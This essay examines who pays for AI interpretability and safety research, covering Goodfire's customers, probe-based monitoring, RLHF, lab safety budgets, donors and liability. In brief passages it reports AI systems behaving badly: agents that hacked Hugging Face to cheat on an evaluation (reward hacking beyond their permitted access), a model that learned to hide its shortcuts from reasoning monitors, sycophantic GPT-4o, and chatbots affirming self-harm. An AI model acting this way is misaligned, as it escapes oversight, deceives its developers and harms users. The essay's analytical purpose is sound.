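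Courts could reward explanation directly by making a company pay damages whenever it couldn't show how its AI had reached a harmful decision. Being able to explain the system would then save the company money even if the number of failures stayed the same. But explanations can also help people sue. A borrower whose refusal letter reveals a questionable reason is more likely to sue than one who never learns the real reason. A lender worried about liability may therefore prefer to send the least informative letter the law allows.

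## Who already pays for interpretability research, and for what?

Some organisations pay people to look inside AI models even though no law requires it, while others, such as a lender that fears lawsuits, may want to explain as little as possible. Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up that sells interpretability tools, is the clearest test of whether interpretability work can be a business.

Investors have put about $207 million into Goodfire, but its funding announcements don't include how much its customers spend. Most of the customers and partners Goodfire names wanted a model that works better or a cheap way to monitor one. Biologists are the main exception, because they want to know what a model has learned. AI laboratories use interpretability mainly to find and fix faults in their own models.

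### A way into closed markets

Amodei argued in 2025 that interpretability could be a commercial advantage. He said firms keep AI out of some financial and safety-critical work because nobody can set firm limits on its behaviour, and a few mistakes there could do great harm. Interpretability could narrow the range of possible errors, and a seller that achieved this could win customers who buy no AI for this work today, even if they never read an explanation. His case therefore doesn't depend on demand for explanations, which few people pay for when they have the choice.

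Suppose a bank loses $3 million a year to errors its staff make when approving payments, and would lose only $1 million if an AI approved them. The bank may still refuse the AI if nobody can rule out a single $500 million mistake. A seller that could rule out such a mistake would win the contract without making the AI more accurate on ordinary payments.

Amodei also hoped to pressure competitors. He told those who didn't want Anthropic to gain "a unique advantage" to invest more in interpretability. If interpretability won Anthropic enough business, its rivals would have to fund the research to keep up, whatever they thought about safety.

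Anthropic can charge extra for limits on errors only while its rivals can't offer the same limits, and they can copy any method that researchers publish. Once every seller can offer them, customers will get them at the normal price. Companies might keep funding the research because none of them could afford to stop, but it would then be a cost of staying in the market and wouldn't bring in extra profit.

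A seller would also need much better methods than Amodei had when he made the argument. Finding some of a model's faults is useful, but the bank wants to know that a particular fault is absent. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the roughly 30 million features Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet were at most about 3% of the total. He aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

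### What Goodfire's $207 million shows

Goodfire's founders set out to test something close to the market case. According to Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of start-ups, chief executive Eric Ho argued in 2023 that companies working on safety could grow faster than non-profits and raise money from different sources. He also thought that start-ups working on short-term safety problems would be well placed to tackle long-term ones.

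Goodfire has changed what it offers with each round of funding. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, described tools for developers who want to debug and edit models. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* promoted Ember, a platform that gave users direct access to a model's features. Its later *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* shifted the emphasis to training models and making scientific discoveries.

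| Date | Money raised | Company's valuation | Main offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million | Not announced | Debugging and editing for developers |
| April 2025 | $50 million | $200 million | Ember |
| February 2026 | $150 million | $1.25 billion | Model training, monitoring and scientific discovery |

These sums came from investors, and the valuation reflects what they hope customers will eventually pay. None of the three announcements gives a revenue figure. Some of the money in the 2025 round came from Anthropic, an AI laboratory that wanted the research done. According to Contrary Research, this investment was Anthropic's first direct one in another company.

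Ember's published prices suggest that Ember alone couldn't have justified Goodfire's later valuation. Contrary Research lists a price of $1.90 per million tokens for the larger of two models and a limit of 50,000 tokens a minute for each organisation. A customer running at that limit continuously for a year would use about 26 billion tokens and pay about $50,000. Goodfire would need 3,000 such customers to earn $150 million a year, though it may have agreed to higher limits for large customers. Contrary Research reported in 2025 that use of Ember was nearly tripling every month, but the users it mentions were hundreds of researchers.

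Ember let developers strengthen or weaken a model's features, much as Anthropic did when it strengthened Claude's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and Claude began mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. But developers could get much of what Ember offered more cheaply by changing the prompt, which is usually enough if they only want a friendlier chatbot.

Goodfire now sells a platform called Silico. According to the research firm Verdantix, the offering includes a downloadable version for individual researchers, a version that companies can run on their own computers, and some consulting. Goodfire also says it works closely with a small number of partners, which makes it harder to tell how many companies would buy Silico off the shelf.

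The highest reported price for interpretability came from another AI laboratory, OpenAI, which explored buying the startup Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. According to a report relayed in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be worth more without the deal.

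A sale price of $5 billion would have been four times Goodfire's February valuation, so investors could make a large profit even if Goodfire never sold much to ordinary companies. Goodfire's staff may have been part of the attraction. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Goodfire.

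### A privacy filter for Rakuten

The customer project with the most public detail is a filter for the Japanese technology company Rakuten. Rakuten's customers type names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses into its AI system. The company wanted to keep this information from reaching the companies that supply its models, according to Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*.

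Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) explains how the filter works:

1. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the customer's message alongside the main model.
2. The filter records the small model's activations at a middle layer, for each token of the message.
3. A sparse autoencoder turns those activations into a list of active features, out of 32,768 possible ones.
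4. A probe, which is a small program trained on activations or features, uses the list to decide whether the token is part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

Goodfire couldn't train the probe on real customers' data, so it used messages written by a language model. It then tested the probe on real messages, which varied more in length and format. The probe that used sparse autoencoder features generalized to these messages much better than one that used raw activations. This surprised the researchers, because most earlier studies had found no such advantage.

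They scored the filter partly by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are personal data, and recall is the share of personal data that the filter flags. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Goodfire's filter scored 96%, about what a filter with 98% precision and 94% recall would score. The small model whose activations the filter reads scored 51% when the researchers asked it to find the personal data, so its activations contained information missing from its answers. Larger models did about as well as the filter when asked, but GPT-5 Mini cost 10 times as much to run and Claude Opus 4.1 cost 500 times as much.

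However, Goodfire also tested an alternative that needed no interpretability, a much smaller language model called DeBERTa that it trained further for this one task. DeBERTa found as much of the personal data as the feature-based probe when an item's exact boundaries had to match, and more when finding at least half of an item was enough. Goodfire acknowledges that customers should sometimes choose this kind of model instead.

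Goodfire's argument for probes is that adding more is cheap. If Rakuten later wanted to detect medical information, it could train another probe on activations it was already recording. With DeBERTa, the alternative, it would have to retrain the model without degrading its existing skills, or run a second model. That is a good reason to buy probes, but it is about the cost of running a filter, and Rakuten didn't need to understand why its AI wrote what it did.

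### Using a model's activations to reduce hallucinations

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Goodfire reports that it halved a language model's hallucinations by using interpretability in reinforcement learning. It describes the general approach as detecting an unwanted behaviour inside the model and acting on the parts responsible. With a probe, training could work like this:

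1. Researchers collect answers from the model and check which claims are true.
2. They record the model's activations while it writes each claim.
3. They train a probe to tell true claims from false ones using only the activations.
4. The probe scores new answers during reinforcement learning, so the model learns to give answers with fewer claims that look false.
5. Researchers check the trained model's answers to new questions against outside sources.

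The usual alternative at step 4 is to have another language model judge every answer, which gets expensive over millions of attempts. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* describes a project in which an interpretability-based method cost about 90 times less per intervention than a language model judge, with no loss on standard benchmarks.

Goodfire's funding announcement claims that a model's hallucinations were halved, but it doesn't give the original rate or describe the test. Halving a 20% rate would remove ten false claims in every hundred, while halving a 2% rate would remove only one. The model might also have learned to make fewer claims. If it used to make 100 claims, 20 of them false, and now makes 50, 10 of them false, its hallucinations have halved but each claim is as likely to be false as before.

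A customer would also want a comparison with a model given the same amount of training with an ordinary judge, because some of the improvement could come from the extra training rather than from interpretability.

The check at step 5 matters because step 4 also rewards false claims that the probe misses. Google had a similar problem when training Gemini. It accidentally penalised the model's written reasoning, which led the model to leave more of its shortcuts unmentioned. If a model learned to make false claims that the probe misses, the probe would undercount hallucinations and be less useful as a monitor afterwards.

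A customer who bought the improved model would be paying for fewer mistakes, just as if the developer had used better training data. The developer still has a reason to fund interpretability if it is the cheapest way to reduce mistakes.

### A candidate biomarker for Alzheimer's disease

Prima Mente, a health-care start-up, paid for interpretability research and learned what a model it had built was relying on, which a more accurate model couldn't have told it. The model looks for signs of Alzheimer's disease in cell-free DNA, loose fragments of DNA that circulate in the blood. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) calls the company one of Goodfire's first customers and reports that Goodfire's researchers found the model mainly considered the length of the fragments. The scientific literature had no data on whether fragment length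 could help diagnose the disease.

A biomarker is something measurable in the body that indicates a disease. To find a biomarker with a model, researchers first have to show that the model can identify patients who weren't in its training data. They then have to find out what the model relies on, for example by altering the fragment length data and checking whether the diagnosis changes. Finally, they have to measure fragment length in a new group of people and see how well it separates those with Alzheimer's from those without.

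Goodfire identified what the model relies on, but neither Goodfire's announcement nor SiliconANGLE's article gives results from a new group of patients. On that evidence, fragment length is a candidate biomarker and not a diagnostic test. The model could be relying on a difference that has nothing to do with the disease. For instance, if the clinic that treated most of the Alzheimer's patients stored its blood samples for longer, the DNA might have broken into shorter pieces.

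Knowing what the model uses helps the customer even if this lead is false, because Prima Mente would otherwise be selling a test that detected how a clinic stored its samples. If the lead is real, doctors might one day measure fragment length directly and not need the model.

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, wanted similar help with Evo 2, its model of DNA. Contrary Research reports that Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on the model and found features that matched known parts of the genome, such as the boundaries between the coding and non-coding stretches of a gene. These matches are good evidence that the method can find real biology, but biologists already knew about the boundaries. However, Arc's co-founder Patrick Hsu says in Goodfire's 2025 announcement that the tools also extracted "novel biological concepts".

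Mayo Clinic, the American hospital group, is also working with Goodfire on models of the genome. When Goodfire announced the partnership, it described aims such as finding biomarkers and removing misleading correlations, but had no results yet. Mayo Clinic disclosed a financial interest in the technology, so its involvement is weaker evidence of demand than a hospital's ordinary purchase would be.

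Science customers don't always want to understand the model. In another project, Goodfire took a model that designs materials and gave it feedback from its own internals. The model then produced about 30% more viable candidates with the desired properties. A company that wants a better battery material could be happy with that result without learning how the model chose its candidates.

### Building an interpretable model from the start

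Goodfire usually studies a model that someone has already trained, and has to work out which combinations of neurons mean something. Guide Labs, another start-up, builds models that are meant to be interpretable from the start.

One way to build such a model is to have it base its decisions on concepts that people recognise. A loan model might first estimate how unstable an applicant's income is and how heavy their debts are, then decide using only those estimates. If it made a bad decision, an employee could see which estimate was wrong, correct it and rerun the last step.

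The model can lose accuracy if something useful in the application doesn't fit any of the chosen concepts. To measure the loss fairly, a researcher would train an ordinary model of the same size on the same data, with the same computing power, and test both on the buyer's work. Suppose the ordinary model is right 95% of the time, the interpretable one 93%, and each mistake costs $1,000. The interpretable model's extra mistakes then cost the buyer an average of $20 per decision, so it is worth choosing only if employees save more than that by correcting its estimates.

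Even this design doesn't guarantee faithful explanations. During training, the model may learn to encode other information in the number labelled "unstable income", which would make the label misleading.

The two approaches also lead to different businesses. A company that sells interpretable models has to compete on quality with every other model developer, which is expensive because the leading laboratories spend so much on training. Goodfire can work on whichever model a customer already has, but only if the customer has access to the model's activations, which a bank that uses Claude over the internet does not have.

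### What AI laboratories use it for

AI laboratories are natural buyers of interpretability research because they have full access to their models and can retrain them when they find a fault. Amodei describes an exercise in which one group at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other groups had to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Anthropic has since used its activation translator to investigate a flaw that nobody had planted, tracing Claude's answers in the wrong language to particular training data.

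Goodfire has similarly investigated models from Ai2, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training methods in full. Goodfire studied preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers and can have side effects. It predicted how the training would change the model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and tested fixes that kept the training's broader improvements. With that information, a laboratory can immediately remove or change the examples.

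Laboratories also want to catch bad behaviour as it happens. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) recounts how hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, in July 2026 while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire found a clear signal in models' activations that accompanies this kind of cheating, and built probes that detect it in real time without relying on the model to write that it is taking a shortcut.

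In November 2026, OpenAI brought Goodfire's researchers inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire as one of four outside groups that will examine its models and safeguards. Goodfire will study the models' internals to monitor and debug training runs and to help with alignment (getting the models to behave as intended). Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

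This is the best evidence so far that an interpretability company can sell to a leading laboratory. Contrary Research had listed in-house teams as a risk to Goodfire, since the organisations that most need its tools can often build their own. OpenAI had the money and staff to do so but still went to Goodfire. However, the demand followed a summer of security breaches and a public promise by Altman to let in independent evaluators. Neither shows that customers were asking for a model they could understand, although fear of losing customers may have made the breaches more urgent.

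Laboratories that fund their own research are also moving away from trying to understand everything about a model. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team said it had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to solving specific problems and measuring whether its methods worked. So customers aren't the only reason the field has become more practical.

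### Who wants to understand the model?

A buyer is paying for the result if they would switch to a cheaper product that gives the same result without revealing anything about the model.

| Purpose | Example | What the buyer wants | Would the buyer switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Rakuten's privacy filter | Fewer leaks at a low running cost | Yes |
| Debugging | OpenAI's training runs | A model with fewer faults | Often |
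| Scientific discovery | Prima Mente's Alzheimer's model | Knowledge of what the model has learned | No |
| Assurance | A bank facing questions from regulators | Evidence that convinces somebody else | If the other party would accept it |

Monitoring gives buyers the least reason to pay for understanding how models work. A probe can work well even if nobody knows why the signal it reads accompanies personal data or cheating. Buyers will fund research on probes as long as probes are cheaper or catch more than other monitors, and DeBERTa's results for Rakuten show that this may not always be the case.

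Debugging needs somewhat more. A developer that knows only that a model behaves badly can try different training data until the problem goes away. Knowing the cause saves some of those attempts and makes the fix less likely to merely hide the fault. Its value depends on what each attempt costs. If a training run costs $2 million and an investigation saves three runs, the developer should be willing to pay up to $6 million for the investigation. If a run costs $500, the same investigation saves only $1,500, and the developer would do better to keep guessing.

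The financial firms that Amodei had in mind may want this kind of help more than explanations for their customers. Glein, Tu and Sirenko credit Goodfire with "highly targeted and efficient model tuning in financial services", though they have an interest in presenting its work favourably because their firm, DFJ Growth, invested in it. Tuning changes what a model does, and a bank can judge it by the results.

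Buyers who use interpretability for scientific discovery have the best reason to pay for real understanding, and they can check what they bought. A biologist can test a claim about fragment length on new blood samples, so a persuasive but false explanation won't satisfy them for long. The drawback for safety research is that these buyers want to understand models of DNA and proteins. Some of the methods also work on language models, as sparse autoencoders do, but nobody can use a catalogue of Evo 2's features to find out whether a chatbot is deceptive.

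Buyers of assurance, by contrast, have to satisfy someone else. The Barclays researchers hoped that mechanistic interpretability would help banks comply with regulation, but a bank needs it only if a regulator won't accept ordinary tests. Two of the four groups in OpenAI's embedded assessments, Apollo Research and Goodfire, serve different audiences. Apollo will publish two reports on whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Goodfire will write mainly for the people who train the models, so OpenAI is chiefly buying its help with debugging and monitoring. Outsiders will have to rely more on the other three groups for assurance.

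## Would customer demand pay for enough safety research?

Goodfire's customers pay for interpretability when it solves their own problems, such as leaked personal data. But much of the harm that safety research could prevent would fall on people who buy nothing from the company doing the research, so valuable research can go undone even when buyers and sellers are both satisfied.

Customer demand has funded research on a large scale when it makes a product noticeably better, but it is much less likely to fund enough research on rare or future catastrophes. Donors pay for some of that research and governments could pay for more, but donors can't make AI companies use the results.

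### A worthwhile project that loses money

Economists distinguish a project's private return, which goes to whoever pays for it, from its social return, which also includes everyone else's gains.

Suppose a safety project would cost an AI company $100 million. The project would make the company's model more reliable and add $60 million to its profit, before subtracting the project's cost. It would also prevent $500 million of expected harm to other people, such as a 10% chance of $5 billion in damage. Society as a whole would gain $560 million for $100 million, but the company would lose $40 million.

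The company might decide differently if courts or regulators made it pay for a share *s* of the harm. The project would then bring it 60 + 500*s* million dollars. At a share of 5%, that is $85 million, and the company would still turn the project down. It would break even at 8%, because 8% of $500 million is the missing $40 million.

The law can therefore change what companies do without charging them for all the harm they cause. The share it has to charge depends on how much customers value the improvement. If customers barely noticed it and it added only $10 million to profit, the company would break even when charged for 18% of the harm.

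### When rivals can copy the result

Many research findings are public goods, meaning that one person's use of them doesn't leave less for others and that it is hard to stop anyone from using them. A published method for catching deceptive models could protect people from deceptive models made by any company, including companies that paid nothing for the research.

Part of the $60 million might come from customers who switch from less reliable competitors. If those competitors copy the method and the company keeps only $30 million, it breaks even at 14% of the harm instead of 8%.

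Copying also prevents more harm, but the company gains nothing from that. Say half of the $500 million is harm that competitors' models would have caused. The company would not have been liable for that half, so only the other $250 million counts. Even if it keeps the full $60 million of profit, it now breaks even at 16%.

Splitting the cost would stop competitors from getting the research for free, but most of the people it protects would still pay nothing. For example, five identical companies might each pay $20 million and gain new customers equally from better models. If they were liable for 5% of the harm, each would gain $12 million in profit and avoid $5 million in liability. That $17 million is less than the $20 million each would pay, so none of them would want to take part.

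### When buyers can't tell who is careful

A hypothetical customer would pay $10 million extra for a model whose maker had tested its safety thoroughly, which costs $8 million. Two suppliers say they have done this testing, but only one has. If the customer can't tell which is honest, it would pay either supplier only about $5 million extra. Even if the careful supplier wins the contract, it loses $3 million on its testing, while a dishonest winner keeps the $5 million. If an outsider could prove who had done the testing, the careful supplier would gain $2 million.

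Outside assessors can provide some of that proof, but they can't always show customers their evidence. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, studied Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks in 2026 and interviewed its staff to find out whether the company's progress had sped up and how much AI had contributed. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them.

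METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That may be a good reason, since the public might be worse off if every laboratory learned how to develop AI faster. But the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement, just as customers have to trust Anthropic's.

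### Safety research that customers did reward

The best evidence that customers can fund safety research is the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017. They wanted to teach AI systems goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down as a formula. OpenAI later used the method to turn GPT-3, which mostly continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which tried to do what the user asked:

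1. People wrote good answers to a set of requests, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. People ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict their rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning trained the first model to write answers that the second model scored highly.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that people preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. The extra training for the large version took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

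A small amount of research on making the model do what people wanted pleased them more than making it a hundred times larger, which made the research a very good investment for a company. Many of the test requests came from OpenAI's customers, so the results were also some evidence of what would sell.

A model can please customers without being safe. InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where it should have used only the text it was given, but it was not significantly less biased, and it usually followed harmful instructions.

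OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, and other AI companies also adopted RLHF. The LessWrong post *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* argues that ChatGPT could not have reached 100 million users so quickly if it had not been helpful. The post doesn't count this as a success for safety, because it also made the industry grow faster.

Customer approval has since helped cause a safety problem. OpenAI said it had started using ChatGPT users' ratings as an extra training signal before GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025. Adding the ratings weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. Users often liked being agreed with, so training on their ratings encouraged the model to agree with them.

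The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits in which families allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm by users who later died by suicide. In the institute's survey, OpenAI described new tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, which use long simulated conversations because some problems don't appear in a single reply. A company has commercial reasons to fund this research, since the victims can be its own customers and their families can sue.

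RLHF also depends on people being able to judge the answers. A customer can tell whether an email is polite, but may not notice a deliberate flaw in ten thousand lines of code. As models take on harder work, customers' ratings become a weaker guide to whether the models are safe.

### Research on harm that customers may never see

A customer will notice within days if a model invents facts or ignores instructions. Research that fixes these faults can pay for itself even if the company cares only about profit. Customers give the company no such incentive to study whether a future model might hide its goals from its developers, because the current model may work well for them without that research.

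Delay also reduces the private return. A company that requires a 15% annual return values $500 million received in ten years at about $124 million today. Even if it received the entire benefit of preventing a disaster ten years from now, it would count only about a quarter of that benefit today.

The grades in the *AI Safety Index* fit this pattern. Seven experts gave the three highest-ranked companies better grades for dealing with current harms than for existential safety, which concerns risks to humanity's survival.

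| Company | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |

The experts may have set a higher standard for existential safety, or thought that nobody yet knew how to achieve it. The grades are also opinions, and they measure safety practices rather than research spending. But companies did better on current harms than on existential safety, as we would expect if customers and courts mostly respond to harm they can see.

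Research that customers would pay for can overlap with safety research. A monitor that catches a programming model cheating on its tests might help detect a more dangerous model later. AI companies also have a strong commercial reason to keep their models from helping someone make a biological weapon, even though most of the victims would not be customers. Customers are least likely to fund work on a problem that has not yet appeared in a product and whose solution would not improve one.

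### What companies spend on safety now

AI companies rarely publish a total budget for safety research, so the best figures cover only parts of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that the company estimated safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July, and AI-driven research took about 12%.

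Safety's share of Anthropic's total computing power must be smaller, because much of that power goes to serving customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one leading laboratory's accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went to something other than serving paying customers. If a laboratory used 73% of its computing power for research and 6% of that for safety, safety would get about 4% of the total.

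These shares are well below some past proposals. Gan notes that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible within a year. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

Safety staffing is similarly low. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) gives a rough count of 373 full-time safety staff at four laboratories, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the share of open jobs in sales and related work rose over a year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Open jobs only show whom a company wants to hire, so these shares can't be compared directly with the safety headcount.

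All of these figures depend on what counts as safety. A safety headcount may leave out an engineer who stops a model from inventing legal cases, and a safety team may spend much of its time improving the product. Some useful research also needs clever people more than computing power.

Safety research is underfunded if there are projects, like the $100 million example, that would do more good than they cost and that nobody funds. A low percentage doesn't prove this, because even 4% could be too much if researchers had no promising ideas left. The percentages do show that the leading companies put far more into making and selling AI than into safety, at a time when customers are paying them record amounts.

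### Does commercial money help interpretability or distort it?

Apart, an organisation that helps start AI safety research teams, argues for commercial funding in *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*. It compares $67 billion a year invested in AI development with $250 million for AI safety. Those figures are out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact amounts. If companies will pay for monitoring and security, start-ups can hire far more researchers than donors could support, and those teams could later work on harder problems. Apart also argues that interpreting an entire large model takes so much computing power that researchers will probably need a business to pay for it.

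A commenter objected that the $67 billion already included a lot of work on reliability, monitoring and interpretability, and this was conceded in the reply. The gap is therefore smaller than Apart suggested. The objection also supports part of the market case, because companies were already funding safety-related work that nobody had counted as safety research.

Apart warns founders that investors want a profit and may push a company away from its original purpose. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* raises the same worry about a whole field. The United States spent 4.4% of its federal budget on the space race at its height, and a rocket that can reach a chosen spot on the moon uses much the same technology as one that can hit a Soviet city. Similarly, a company might pay for interpretability because seeing inside a model helps the company find inefficiencies and build a stronger one. The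 researchers would believe they were making AI safer while mainly making it more capable.

Commenters on the post disputed how much of this was happening. One argued that nobody had used interpretability to make a major capability advance that wouldn't have happened anyway. In this commenter's view, researchers choose interpretability because it offers clear projects and quick results, and a company that cared only about capability would have better things to fund.

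In another reply, a commenter agreed that commercial incentives shape a large share of safety work at AI companies, but doubted that they explain much of the funding for interpretability. The commenter guessed, from personal experience and without detailed justification, that direct commercial value accounts for less than half of the funding for staff who work on preventing an AI takeover. Companies may also fund such work because their leaders are worried about AI, or because it attracts talented staff and makes the company look responsible. In a later review, the post's author mostly stood by the main claim but acknowledged other explanations for the field's popularity, including that it prepares people for ordinary jobs in machine learning.

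Potts sees model improvements that come from interpretability as proof that the field is useful, while the rocket post presents them as a danger. One of his examples is the discovery of induction heads, parts of a model that help it continue a pattern it has seen before, which helped researchers design alternatives to the standard architecture for language models. The rocket post has a similar example, a more efficient design called Hyena that researchers evaluated with interpretability benchmarks.

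Potts concedes that interpretability had done little for safety by August 2025, but he still thinks it is worth funding. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on extensive behavioural testing in the near term and invest seriously in interpretability for the long term. He expects behavioural tests to start failing as stakes rise and scenarios become more adversarial. Anthropic's evidence that Claude sometimes suspects it is being tested makes that expectation more plausible.

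This is a good reason to fund interpretability, but few customers will pay for it, because the tool becomes essential only when today's tests stop working. Potts also advises the field to achieve more concrete improvements in models and to diversify away from AI safety. Doing so would make interpretability easier to sell, but it would also push the research in the direction that worries the rocket post's author.

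The replies were right that interpretability had not yet done much for capability, but this is changing. Goodfire now uses it to train models, so the commercial motive is stronger than it was during that debate. A company's research can serve both safety and profit for years. The company has to choose between them when a project stops helping the product or reveals a problem that would delay a release.

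### Donors and governments

Donors can fund research that nobody wants to buy. They gave roughly $550 million to AI safety in 2025 and may give about $1.8 billion in 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
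| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Smaller funders | About $30 million | About $50 million |

These estimates come from public information, count some money twice because funders give to one another, and cover more than technical research. Even so, donors now pay for a substantial amount of work. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025 from several funders, including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

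The money comes from few sources. Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, provided about 72% of the 2025 total. If its priorities changed, many researchers would have to find another funder quickly.

Some charitable money also depends on AI companies doing well. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI and has initially committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", which includes safety research. Customers who make OpenAI more valuable therefore increase what the foundation can spend, even if they don't care about safety. But the foundation would lose money if its research led to rules that hurt OpenAI's sales. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports concern that independent safety groups have close ties to the industry and share its investors and funders.

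Donors can fund research to find a solution, but they can't make companies adopt it. For example, longer reasoning is easier to monitor, but the company has to pay for the extra computing power every time a customer uses the model.

Governments can fund safety research with money raised from the whole public, which is the usual way to pay for public goods, and they can require companies to use the results. Gan mentions that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI, should fund this research. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion expanding AI over five years, or about $1.4 trillion a year. A 1% levy on all of that spending would raise $14 billion a year, nearly eight times what the main donors expect to give in 2026, though a tax on chips alone would raise less.

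It isn't clear that the field could spend $14 billion well, since good researchers take years to train. Governments face a version of the copying problem too, because a country that pays for safety research shares the benefit with countries that don't. They may also not want to intervene. Chan and Huamani report that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

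### Liability, shared rules and company missions

Liability funds safety best when the victim can identify what caused the harm and the company can afford to pay for it. A family can sue over a chatbot's advice, but nobody could recover full damages for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth.

For example, the $500 million of expected harm could be a one-in-10,000 chance of $5 trillion in damage. If the company could pay at most $200 billion, its expected liability would be only $20 million, even if the law made it responsible for all the damage. The project would earn $80 million in total and still lose money. If the same $500 million were a 10% chance of $5 billion, full liability would make the project very profitable.

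Common standards can help when a company fears that caution will put it behind less careful competitors. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some said their decision to pause would depend on their competitors. A rule that applied to every company would remove that excuse, at least in the countries that adopted it.

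If a rule requires more safety research, the computing power for it has to come from another use. Gan models a regulator who can take it from customers or from capability research, which makes models more powerful. The laboratory starts with 50% of its computing power going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Taking computing power from customers gives them less service now but keeps new models on schedule. Taking it from capability research delays new models, which also leaves customers worse off.

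In Gan's main scenario, the laboratory should take computing power for safety research from customers rather than from capability research if customers can use more than 63.5% of its computing power once the period of rapid progress ends. During that period, customers give up services worth about two months of normal use, and the laboratory does more of the added safety research near the start. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 51%. The 75% is an assumption, so these figures illustrate the model and are not a forecast. The result also depends on the laboratory's starting position. For the laboratory whose accounts show that at least 73% of computing costs go to uses other than serving paying customers, Gan finds that the computing power should come from capability research.

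Either way, customers would help fund safety research by receiving less, without having asked for it. Such a rule would also be hard to enforce. Gan points out that it is difficult to tell safety research from capability research, and that legitimate safety research can advance capability. A company told to spend 20% on safety could relabel work it was already doing to improve its products.

Companies can also fund research because their leaders believe in it, even when it reduces profit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to follow its mission. He also wants competitors to copy Anthropic's safety methods, which a company that cared only about profit might try to prevent.

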